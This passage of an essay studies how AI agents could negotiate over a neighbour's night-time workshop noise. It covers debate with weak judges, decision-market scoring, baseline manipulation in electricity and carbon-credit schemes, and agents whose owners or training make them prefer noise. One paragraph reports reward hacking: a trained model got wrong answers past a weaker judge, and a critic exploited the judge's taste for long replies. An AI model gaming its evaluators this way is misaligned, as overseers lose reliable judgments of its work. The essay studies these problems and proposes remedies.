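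*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without checking them. Among the correct rulings reviewed, one of these judges had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

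Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected changed little. An arbiter would want Ben's delegate to help it clear fewer empty threats without condemning more honest warnings. To do that, the delegate would have to know something about the workshop that the arbiter had missed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a hearing could consist of Ana's statement, one reply from Ben's delegate and a ruling.

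Agents may also learn to exploit a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its answers were right. Trained alone, the stronger model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. With a critic arguing against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But in early trials, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long replies. It wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, which made its arguments somewhat less clear. A tribunal could easily impose the same limit on both sides.

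An agent may also be more persuasive when it is sincere. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for what they believe, which favours the correct prediction only when the agent knows which one is correct.

All these researchers could check the judges' rulings because they knew the right answers or had experts' verdicts on them. No one has a comparable answer for what Ana's workshop would have done, so it is hard to find out whether a tribunal is good at choosing between predictions.

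### Grading a forecast about something that did not happen

Weather forecasters improve partly because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather. But a baseline can't be checked this way, because Ben's answer can affect whether the machines run.

Economists and computer scientists have met the same problem in decision markets, where experts predict the result of each option and an organisation then chooses one. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied the obvious rule of choosing the option with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that a large class of scoring methods fails to give a single expert good incentives under this rule, and that traders in such a market can always gain by exaggerating. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, trace the problem to the rejected options, because nobody can check forecasts of what would have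 happened under them. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* adds that markets on rejected options are void, so an expert can distort them without losing money.

Suppose the arbiter pays an outside forecaster to estimate the chance that Ana would have run, and lets the proposal through only if the forecast is above 0.4. The arbiter must block a proposal to see what the workshop does when no payment is possible, so it can fine the forecaster for errors only in those cases. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.3 then does best to say 0.41, because the proposal goes through and nobody grades the forecast.

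The remedy is to leave part of the decision to chance. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises a theorem by Chen and colleagues that forecasters in a decision market do strictly best by reporting honestly if and only if the choice is random and every option has some chance of being taken. Payoffs must be weighted more heavily when a rarely chosen option is taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that with the right weights, a forecaster expects the same payoff as if every option were going to be tried.

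For Ana and Ben, the arbiter could block 5% of proposals at random, whatever the forecast. It would grade forecasters only on those, using squared error, and multiply each error by 20 to make up for the 95% it can't grade. If a forecaster says 0.3 and the machines run, the squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. If they stay off, it is 0.3², or 0.09. When the true chance is 0.3, the average is

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

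The blocking and the weight cancel out (0.05 × 20 = 1), so 0.21 is also the forecaster's expected loss per proposal. Any other forecast does worse:

| Forecast | Error if the machines run | Error if they stay off | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

For any forecast, the expected loss is 0.21 plus the square of its distance from 0.3. The original claims of 0.9 and 0.1 would have expected losses of 0.57 and 0.25.

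### The price of blocking at random

A single case is almost no evidence of who forecasts well. If the machines run, the forecaster that gave 0.9 will look better than the one that gave 0.3. If all cases were like this one, the arbiter would need about ten blocked proposals to show with reasonable confidence that 0.3 was a better forecast than 0.9, and about 84 to show that it was better than 0.1. If 5% of proposals are blocked, the first comparison would require about 200 proposals and the second almost 1,700. Ana's workshop would never generate that many, so the arbiter would have to grade forecasters across a whole city.

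Blocking a proposal can also harm the neighbours. If the book turns out to be full, the machines run and the neighbours lose 700 between them that month. With a 0.3 chance of a full book, the average loss is 10.50 per proposal, whether or not it is blocked (0.05 × 0.3 × 700), or about 17,600 across the 1,680 proposals behind those 84 blocked cases. A levy of 9 on each proposal would cover the 600 that each of the Bens loses by not getting a deal. It wouldn't make up for their lost sleep, and they might fairly object to having to take part in the experiment.

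Blocking less often means less lost sleep but makes the grading more erratic. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that very small probabilities lead to widely varying rewards and large worst-case losses. With a 5% blocking rate, an honest forecast of 0.3 receives a weighted penalty of 9.8 if the proposal is blocked and the machines run. With a 1% rate and a weight of 100, the penalty is 49.

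The arbiter also has to block every deal the draw selects, even when a bank has confirmed that the book is full. If it made exceptions for proposals with a forecast above 0.9, forecasters could avoid being graded by saying 0.95.

According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, a fixed rule can replace deliberate random blocking if several forecasters report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. Under certain technical conditions, it is enough that none of them knows which decision will follow. AI forecasters might not stay uncertain, because two copies of the same model could guess each other's answers.

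*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes the other alternative, which is to grade forecasts about something people can observe whatever the decision. For the workshop, this could be how many customers ask for work by the tenth of the month. Their requests arrive whether or not Ana has sold her nights to Ben, so the arbiter can grade every forecast without blocking any sale to do so. It would still have to judge how many requests would have been enough to make Ana run the machines.

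### Forecasters with nothing at stake

Random blocking can't keep Ana's agent honest at a reasonable price, because the agent can run the machines to make its forecast come true. Ben's delegate has no control over the machines, but it has a stake in the ruling. If its forecast set the price, each 0.01 it took off the forecast would save Ben nearly 4. A forecast that is 0.01 too low adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared-error loss, so to keep the delegate within 0.01 of the truth, the arbiter would have to charge 19,000 for each point of loss. If the delegate honestly forecast 0.3, the random draw blocked the proposal and the machines ran, Ben would owe 186,200.

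An outsider with no interest in either neighbour needs only a small incentive to be accurate. At 10 per point, the same bad luck would cost it 98, and a forecast of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would save it 0.40 per proposal on average. That is too little to hire someone to study Ana's order book, but it might cover the running costs of a model that made thousands of forecasts a month. The arbiter would have to check that the model's owner had no deal with Ana, because even a modest bribe would be worth more than the grades.

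## Whether agents can shift the baseline by changing their plans

Even an honest, perfectly accurate forecaster can give Ana the ruling she wants, because she can change what she would really do. Her agent then doesn't need to lie about her plans.

Suppose her order book is empty, so a month of night work would lose her 50. A customer offers a standing order for a part and will pay whenever she delivers. The order requires her to buy 60 worth of special material every month, which she can't return or use for anything else. Once she has paid for the material, a month of night work brings in 40. The order loses her 20 a month overall, so on its merits she would turn it down. She signs it anyway, and her agent asks Ben for 400.

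| Ana's monthly result | Without the order | With the order |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet nights, no payment | 0 | −60 |
| Night work, no payment | −50 | −20 |
| Ben pays 400, quiet nights | 400 | 340 |

The order is genuine, and the customer will confirm it. Ben's delegate, an arbiter and a copy of Ana's agent would all correctly predict that the machines will run if Ben refuses.

Under Schelling's pre-threat baseline, this would be a warning, because running the machines was already in Ana's interest just before the message. Under Elhauge's no-threat baseline, it is still a contrived threat, because Ana would not have signed without the chance to charge Ben, and the machines would have stayed off. Elhauge applies the same reasoning to commitments, debts and costs that people take on to strengthen a threat, however credible they make it.

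Once Ana has signed, blocking the deal hurts both neighbours, since she loses 20 and Ben loses 1,000. The reason to block it is that she would not have signed if she had expected a block. But she gains 340 when a deal goes through and loses only 20 when it doesn't, so signing is worthwhile if her chance of getting paid is above one in 18. An arbiter that allowed the deal in one case out of ten, out of pity for Ben, would be too lenient to deter her.

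### Choosing a threat for its price

John Nash analysed this kind of choice in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and those choices determine how they divide the gains from agreeing. If they can pay each other, they split equally whatever they gain by avoiding the threatened outcome.

With an empty book and no standing order, night work would cost Ana 50 and Ben 1,000. Avoiding it saves them 1,050, or 525 each, so Ben pays Ana 475. The payment rises by 0.50 for each extra 1 the threatened work would cost Ben and falls by 0.50 for each extra 1 it would cost Ana. If Ana had an older machine that would lose her 150 a month and cost Ben 1,400, she would threaten to run it instead, and Ben would pay her 625.

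Nash assumed that both sides have to carry out their threats if they don't agree. Without the standing order, Ana might back down to save 50. The order makes it profitable for her to follow through, so her threat is credible even without Nash's assumption.

### Nuisances made for sale

Economists have long argued about whether Coase's bargains invite this behaviour. If a farmer will pay a rancher to keep fewer cattle, the rancher has a reason to keep more than he otherwise would, or to say that he will. G. A. Mumey raised the problem in 1971 in *The "Coase Theorem": A Reexamination*. In a lecture on blackmail published in 1988, Coase pointed out that blackmailers spend resources finding information and then take money to keep it hidden, so their work produces nothing of value. Ana's spending on material is wasteful in a similar way, because she hopes never to use what she buys.

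The objection is that the prospect of a deal changes what Ana does beforehand. It leaves Coase's argument intact for noise that is already coming.

If the delivery trucks in Krier's example had the right to pass, residents would have to pay them to stay away, and a haulier's agent could plan trips it didn't need so that residents would pay to have them rerouted. Giving residents the right to clean air would stop this, but a resident's agent could then move the nursery to the front of the house to justify charging the trucks more. Krier doesn't discuss either scheme. He would take the starting rights from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

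He does propose a fee for people who repeatedly name very high prices, set as a percentage of the price they claim. That might discourage the resident, but it would do little to deter Ana, whose price is well below the harm she threatens. A 10% fee would cost her 40 and still leave her with 300.

### The dispute over credible threats

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, defend a test that Ana's standing order would seem to pass. They consider a seller who has agreed to deliver goods at a price *p* and whose costs then rise to *C*. If breaking the contract would cost the seller *D* in damages, its threat to stop deliveries is credible when

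*C* − *p* > *D*.

They argue that courts should then enforce a price rise, even if the buyer had no real choice, because otherwise the seller will break the contract.

Their main example is *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco*, about a three-year contract for brake parts. Two years in, the seller was losing money and threatened to close unless the buyer agreed to pay 30% more. A month later, it demanded another 30%. The court refused to enforce either increase because the buyer had no good alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think the threat was credible, since the seller's board had already decided to close the business and it did close after the contract ended. Elhauge's test would probably give the same answer, because the seller seems to have been ready to close whether or not it could ask for more.

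The tests appear to give different answers when the seller creates its own reason to stop. Suppose the price is 100, the seller's costs have risen to 130 and breaking the contract would cost it 40. The seller would lose only 30 by delivering, so its threat to stop isn't credible. If it deliberately raises its costs to 145, it would lose 45 by delivering, and the threat becomes credible. It could also make the threat credible by borrowing so heavily that the buyer would have to wait behind other creditors and could collect only 20 in damages.

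Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that such efforts are wasteful and weaken the case for their test. They would let courts refuse to enforce a price rise if the seller can be shown to have manipulated the credibility of its threat. Elhauge replies that his test needs no such exception, because a seller with no chance to make a threat would not have raised its costs or stopped delivering.

Both sides would therefore block Ana's deal if they knew why she had signed the order. Elhauge's rule is neater, but it doesn't make Ana's reason any easier to discover. Neglect is even harder to detect, because courts can spot an added cost more easily than a precaution nobody took. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar mention a supplier that fails to find a second source of materials, and a producer that leaves a labour dispute unresolved. If Ana stopped looking for daytime customers until night work became her best option,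 a court would have to guess how hard she would have looked if she had not hoped to charge Ben. Neglect usually hurts the neglectful party too, which limits the problem.

### A paper mill and a baseball stadium

There are well-documented cases of customers shifting their baselines in electricity programmes that pay them to use less. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) settled one involving the Rumford paper mill in Maine. The mill normally generated almost all its own electricity. In July 2007, the regional grid operator measured the mill's purchases over five days to set its baseline. The mill turned its generator down on those days and bought replacement power for $120,000. It then returned to normal generation and claimed the drop in purchases as a reduction in electricity use.

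As long as the operator kept accepting the mill's offers to cut consumption, it left the baseline unchanged. The mill therefore made an offer every working day until early February 2008, nearly always at the minimum price. It received $2,836,419, almost 24 times what it had spent on the extra power, without reducing its consumption.

The purchases that the operator measured were real, but the mill had cut nothing compared with what it would have done without the programme. The journalist Tux Turkel reported that the mill's consultants maintained that they had broken no rules and that the programme had a design flaw. FERC's investigators considered the mill's conduct fraud because it had misrepresented its typical consumption. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violation.

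The settlement also shows how hard it can be to make a penalty deter. The mill agreed to pay a $10 million fine and repay the money, but it was bankrupt, so FERC accepted $3,036,419 in all, only $200,000 more than the mill had received. If the mill had expected to pay the full amount when caught, the scheme would have been worth trying only if the chance of getting caught was below about 21%. For the amount it actually paid, that threshold rises to about 89%, ignoring legal costs. An agent that made its threats through a company with no assets would be in a similar position.

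FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) settled allegations against a second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, over the same programme. Lincoln agreed to a $5 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the allegations.

A Baltimore case involved a much shorter baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, a company that signed up customers for these programmes, describes one way to measure a cut: comparing consumption during an emergency with consumption in the two hours before it. Staff at the Maryland Stadium Authority testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could beforehand. In September 2010, the grid operator announced an emergency that would start in two hours. Just afterwards, witnesses saw the lights come on at the Orioles' baseball park, although there was no home game that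 day.

Enerwise agreed to a $780,000 penalty and $500,000 of technical improvements. It also gave up $20,726 in profits from promising the output of unreliable generators. The extra lighting itself earned nothing in 2010 because the grid operator noticed it. Floodlights over an empty stadium are unusually easy to spot, but a passerby could not have seen that the mill in Maine was buying power it didn't need.

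### Waste gas made for destruction

Some factories appear to have produced more pollution to be paid for destroying it. Under a United Nations scheme called Joint Implementation, they could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23 and SF6, two powerful greenhouse gases that form as waste when other chemicals are made. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* explains that destroying these gases cost less than the credits were worth, so a factory could profit by producing more of them to destroy.

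Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* summarises a 2015 study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of Russian plants in the scheme. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 production to 16.9% once the plant could earn credits. Waste at the plants increased without a matching increase in useful products. Schneider estimated that the plants received between 28 million and 33 million extra credits, worth more than €20 each in 2008 but less than €1 by 2015.

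Reports of the study differ on the dates. Scientific American gives the 16.9% figure for 2008 to 2010, while Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* says the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased production. Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. But *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found the pattern outside Russia too. In a similar scheme for developing countries, plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

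This is close to Mumey's worry about Coase, except that the factories didn't have to threaten anybody. The scheme assumed they would otherwise release the gas, and paid them for each tonne they destroyed. If a rule let Ana charge for every night she would otherwise have worked, she would have the same reason to plan more night work.

### Agents built to want the noise

A factory has to buy equipment or materials to change its plans, but the owner of an AI agent may be able to change the agent's plans with one sentence. Suppose Ana instructs her agent to treat leaving the machines idle for a month as a loss of 60. Running them with no orders loses 50, so the agent now prefers to run them and can truthfully tell Ben that it would have done so anyway.

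Most ways of inspecting an agent would miss this. A search for signs of lying would find none, and a copy of the agent would run the machines even in a simulated world without neighbours to charge. Elhauge's question is about an earlier stage, namely which agent Ana would have had if no agent of hers could ever have made a threat. Elhauge raises a similar possibility about people, that they may become the sort who carry out threats because this makes their threats more believable.

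The instruction is cheaper for Ana than the standing order, since it costs her nothing if Ben pays and 50 if he doesn't. But she could withdraw it as soon as he refused, so his delegate might not take it seriously. She could fix this by using self-binding code that locks the instruction for a month, or a model whose developer has trained the preference into it.

Training can shift the baseline even if nobody intended a threat. Suppose one model on the market leaves unprofitable machines off and another runs them anyway. If Ben pays whenever a workshop would really run, the second model earns Ana 400 more in every month with an empty order book, or 2,800 more over ten typical months. Owners who compare earnings will choose it, and developers will make more models like it. The records may contain no plan to obtain these payments, but Elhauge's test still applies because it doesn't depend on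 anyone's purpose. Owners would not have chosen the second model if their neighbours' payments had been impossible, since it loses money without them.

### Fixing the baseline at an earlier date

The simplest remedy is to judge Ana's business as it stood before she could have started preparing. If the baseline were taken from last spring, a standing order signed in June would not change it. An inspector could do the same for an agent by running last spring's version with last spring's instructions.

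The baseline date has to come before people know that it will matter. The Rumford mill knew which five days would count, and the stadium had two hours' notice. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, some plants in the scheme for developing countries increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines. Those plants received too many credits and others too few, and the study suggests that these errors may have cancelled out. Ben has only one neighbour with a workshop, so he could not rely on errors cancelling out across several.

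Choosing the date at random afterwards would help when manipulation is expensive. If the operator had picked the mill's five days from the 26 weeks before the mill applied, inflating purchases in all of those weeks would have cost the mill about $3.1 million at the same rate, more than it received over the next six months. But Ana could keep up her standing order for a year for 240 and recover that from Ben's first payment. Her neighbours would also have a year of noise while she built up her record.

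An early date also leaves out later honest changes. If half of Ana's full order books came from customers who had arrived since that date, the rule would block half of her honest warnings and raise Ben's average loss from 120 to 210 a month.

Ben's delegate could apply this remedy itself if it had kept a log of the nights when the machines ran. An arbiter could use Ana's records if their dates were reliable. Even Ana's agent could report what the workshop was doing on a given day, as long as somebody else chose the day.

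### Accepting only reasons outside the proposer's control

Elhauge cites a 1986 federal appeals decision, *T & S Brass and Bronze Works v. Pic-Air*, which required a reason "outside the control of the party seeking the modification". A supplier's price rise would qualify, but a cost Ana had chosen to take on would not. The arbiter wouldn't have to establish why she had taken it on.

Read strictly, the rule excludes too much. Ana can refuse any order, so even an ordinary full order book is partly under her control. It would make more sense to treat customers' requests and the prices they offer as outside her control, then ask what a workshop trying to make money would have done with them. The standing order fails this test because such a workshop would not accept it at a loss of 20 a month.

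This version also deals with agents built to want the noise. An owner controls her agent's instructions and chooses its model, so its preferences would not count as a reason for making noise. The arbiter would instead predict what an agent that only sought profit would do with Ana's real opportunities. Some sincere people would lose out under this rule. If Ana worked at night because she slept badly and liked being around her machines, Ben could not make an enforceable deal for quiet.

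An arbiter is best placed to apply this rule because it can question customers and suppliers. Ben's delegate could apply it roughly, using market prices and whatever customers would confirm. Ana's agent could supply the evidence but shouldn't decide what counts as outside her control.

The arbiter also has to be independent of anyone who gains from its decision. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent additional emissions cuts, and conclude that host-country oversight alone is not enough. Scientific American reports that only 3% of the credits came from projects with international oversight.

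### Tracing why the plan exists

Under Elhauge's test, the more exact remedy is to ask whether Ana would have signed the order if she could never have charged Ben. The best evidence is whether the order made sense without his money, which it probably did if it earned 20 a month and did not if it lost 20. At Rumford, the consultant had proposed turning down the generator specifically for the days that set the baseline, and the mill expected to recover the $120,000 within a week.

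Small losses are harder to interpret because businesses often accept a bad first order to win a customer, and Ana could say that she had done so. Running the machines would let her avoid a fine for leaving them off, but not a fine for signing the order. If an arbiter recognised half of the orders signed to shift the baseline, a fine above 320 would make them unprofitable. If it recognised only one in five, the fine would have to exceed 1,340, and mistakes about genuine first orders would be expensive.

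Instructions to an AI agent may be easier to trace than a person's motives. A saved history could show that Ana added the line about idle machines the day before her agent first wrote to Ben. Preferences from training are harder to trace, and the agent may be unable to explain them. An arbiter could compare workshops that use the same model. If owners on residential streets choose a model that tends to keep machines running, while owners on industrial estates, who have no neighbours to pay them, avoid it, the payments are a likely reason.

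Only an arbiter with access to many workshops and to developers' records could do this well. Ben's delegate would see only one workshop, from the outside. Ana's agent could hand over its instructions, but its account of its preferences would be weak evidence even if sincere.

### Capping the price

Another remedy lets the deal go ahead but removes the profit. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest that when a threat is credible, the law could cap the new price near the lowest price at which the seller would perform. This would work against the standing order, though they don't present it as a remedy for manipulation.

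Once Ana has bought the material, night work brings in 40, so she should accept anything above 40 to stop. If the cap is 10 above her minimum, Ben pays 50 and she ends up 10 worse off than if she had never signed. She loses money on the order under any cap less than 20 above her minimum. If her book really is full, her minimum is 300, so a cap of 310 still gives her a small incentive to propose honestly. If Ana signs the order anyway, Ben can still buy his quiet nights, which he couldn't do if the arbiter blocked the deal.

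The arbiter would have to calculate the minimum from Ana's accounts and ignore what her agent says idle machines are worth. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warn that courts may find it easier to tell that a price is too low than to work out the right one. Here, an error of more than 10 could make the standing order profitable again or leave an honest Ana with no reason to sell.

Ben's delegate could make Ana an offer without waiting for a demand. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that a buyer can promise to pay exactly what the seller needs to break even, as long as a court will enforce the promise and can determine the amount. The delegate could promise Ana the same and let the arbiter determine the amount.
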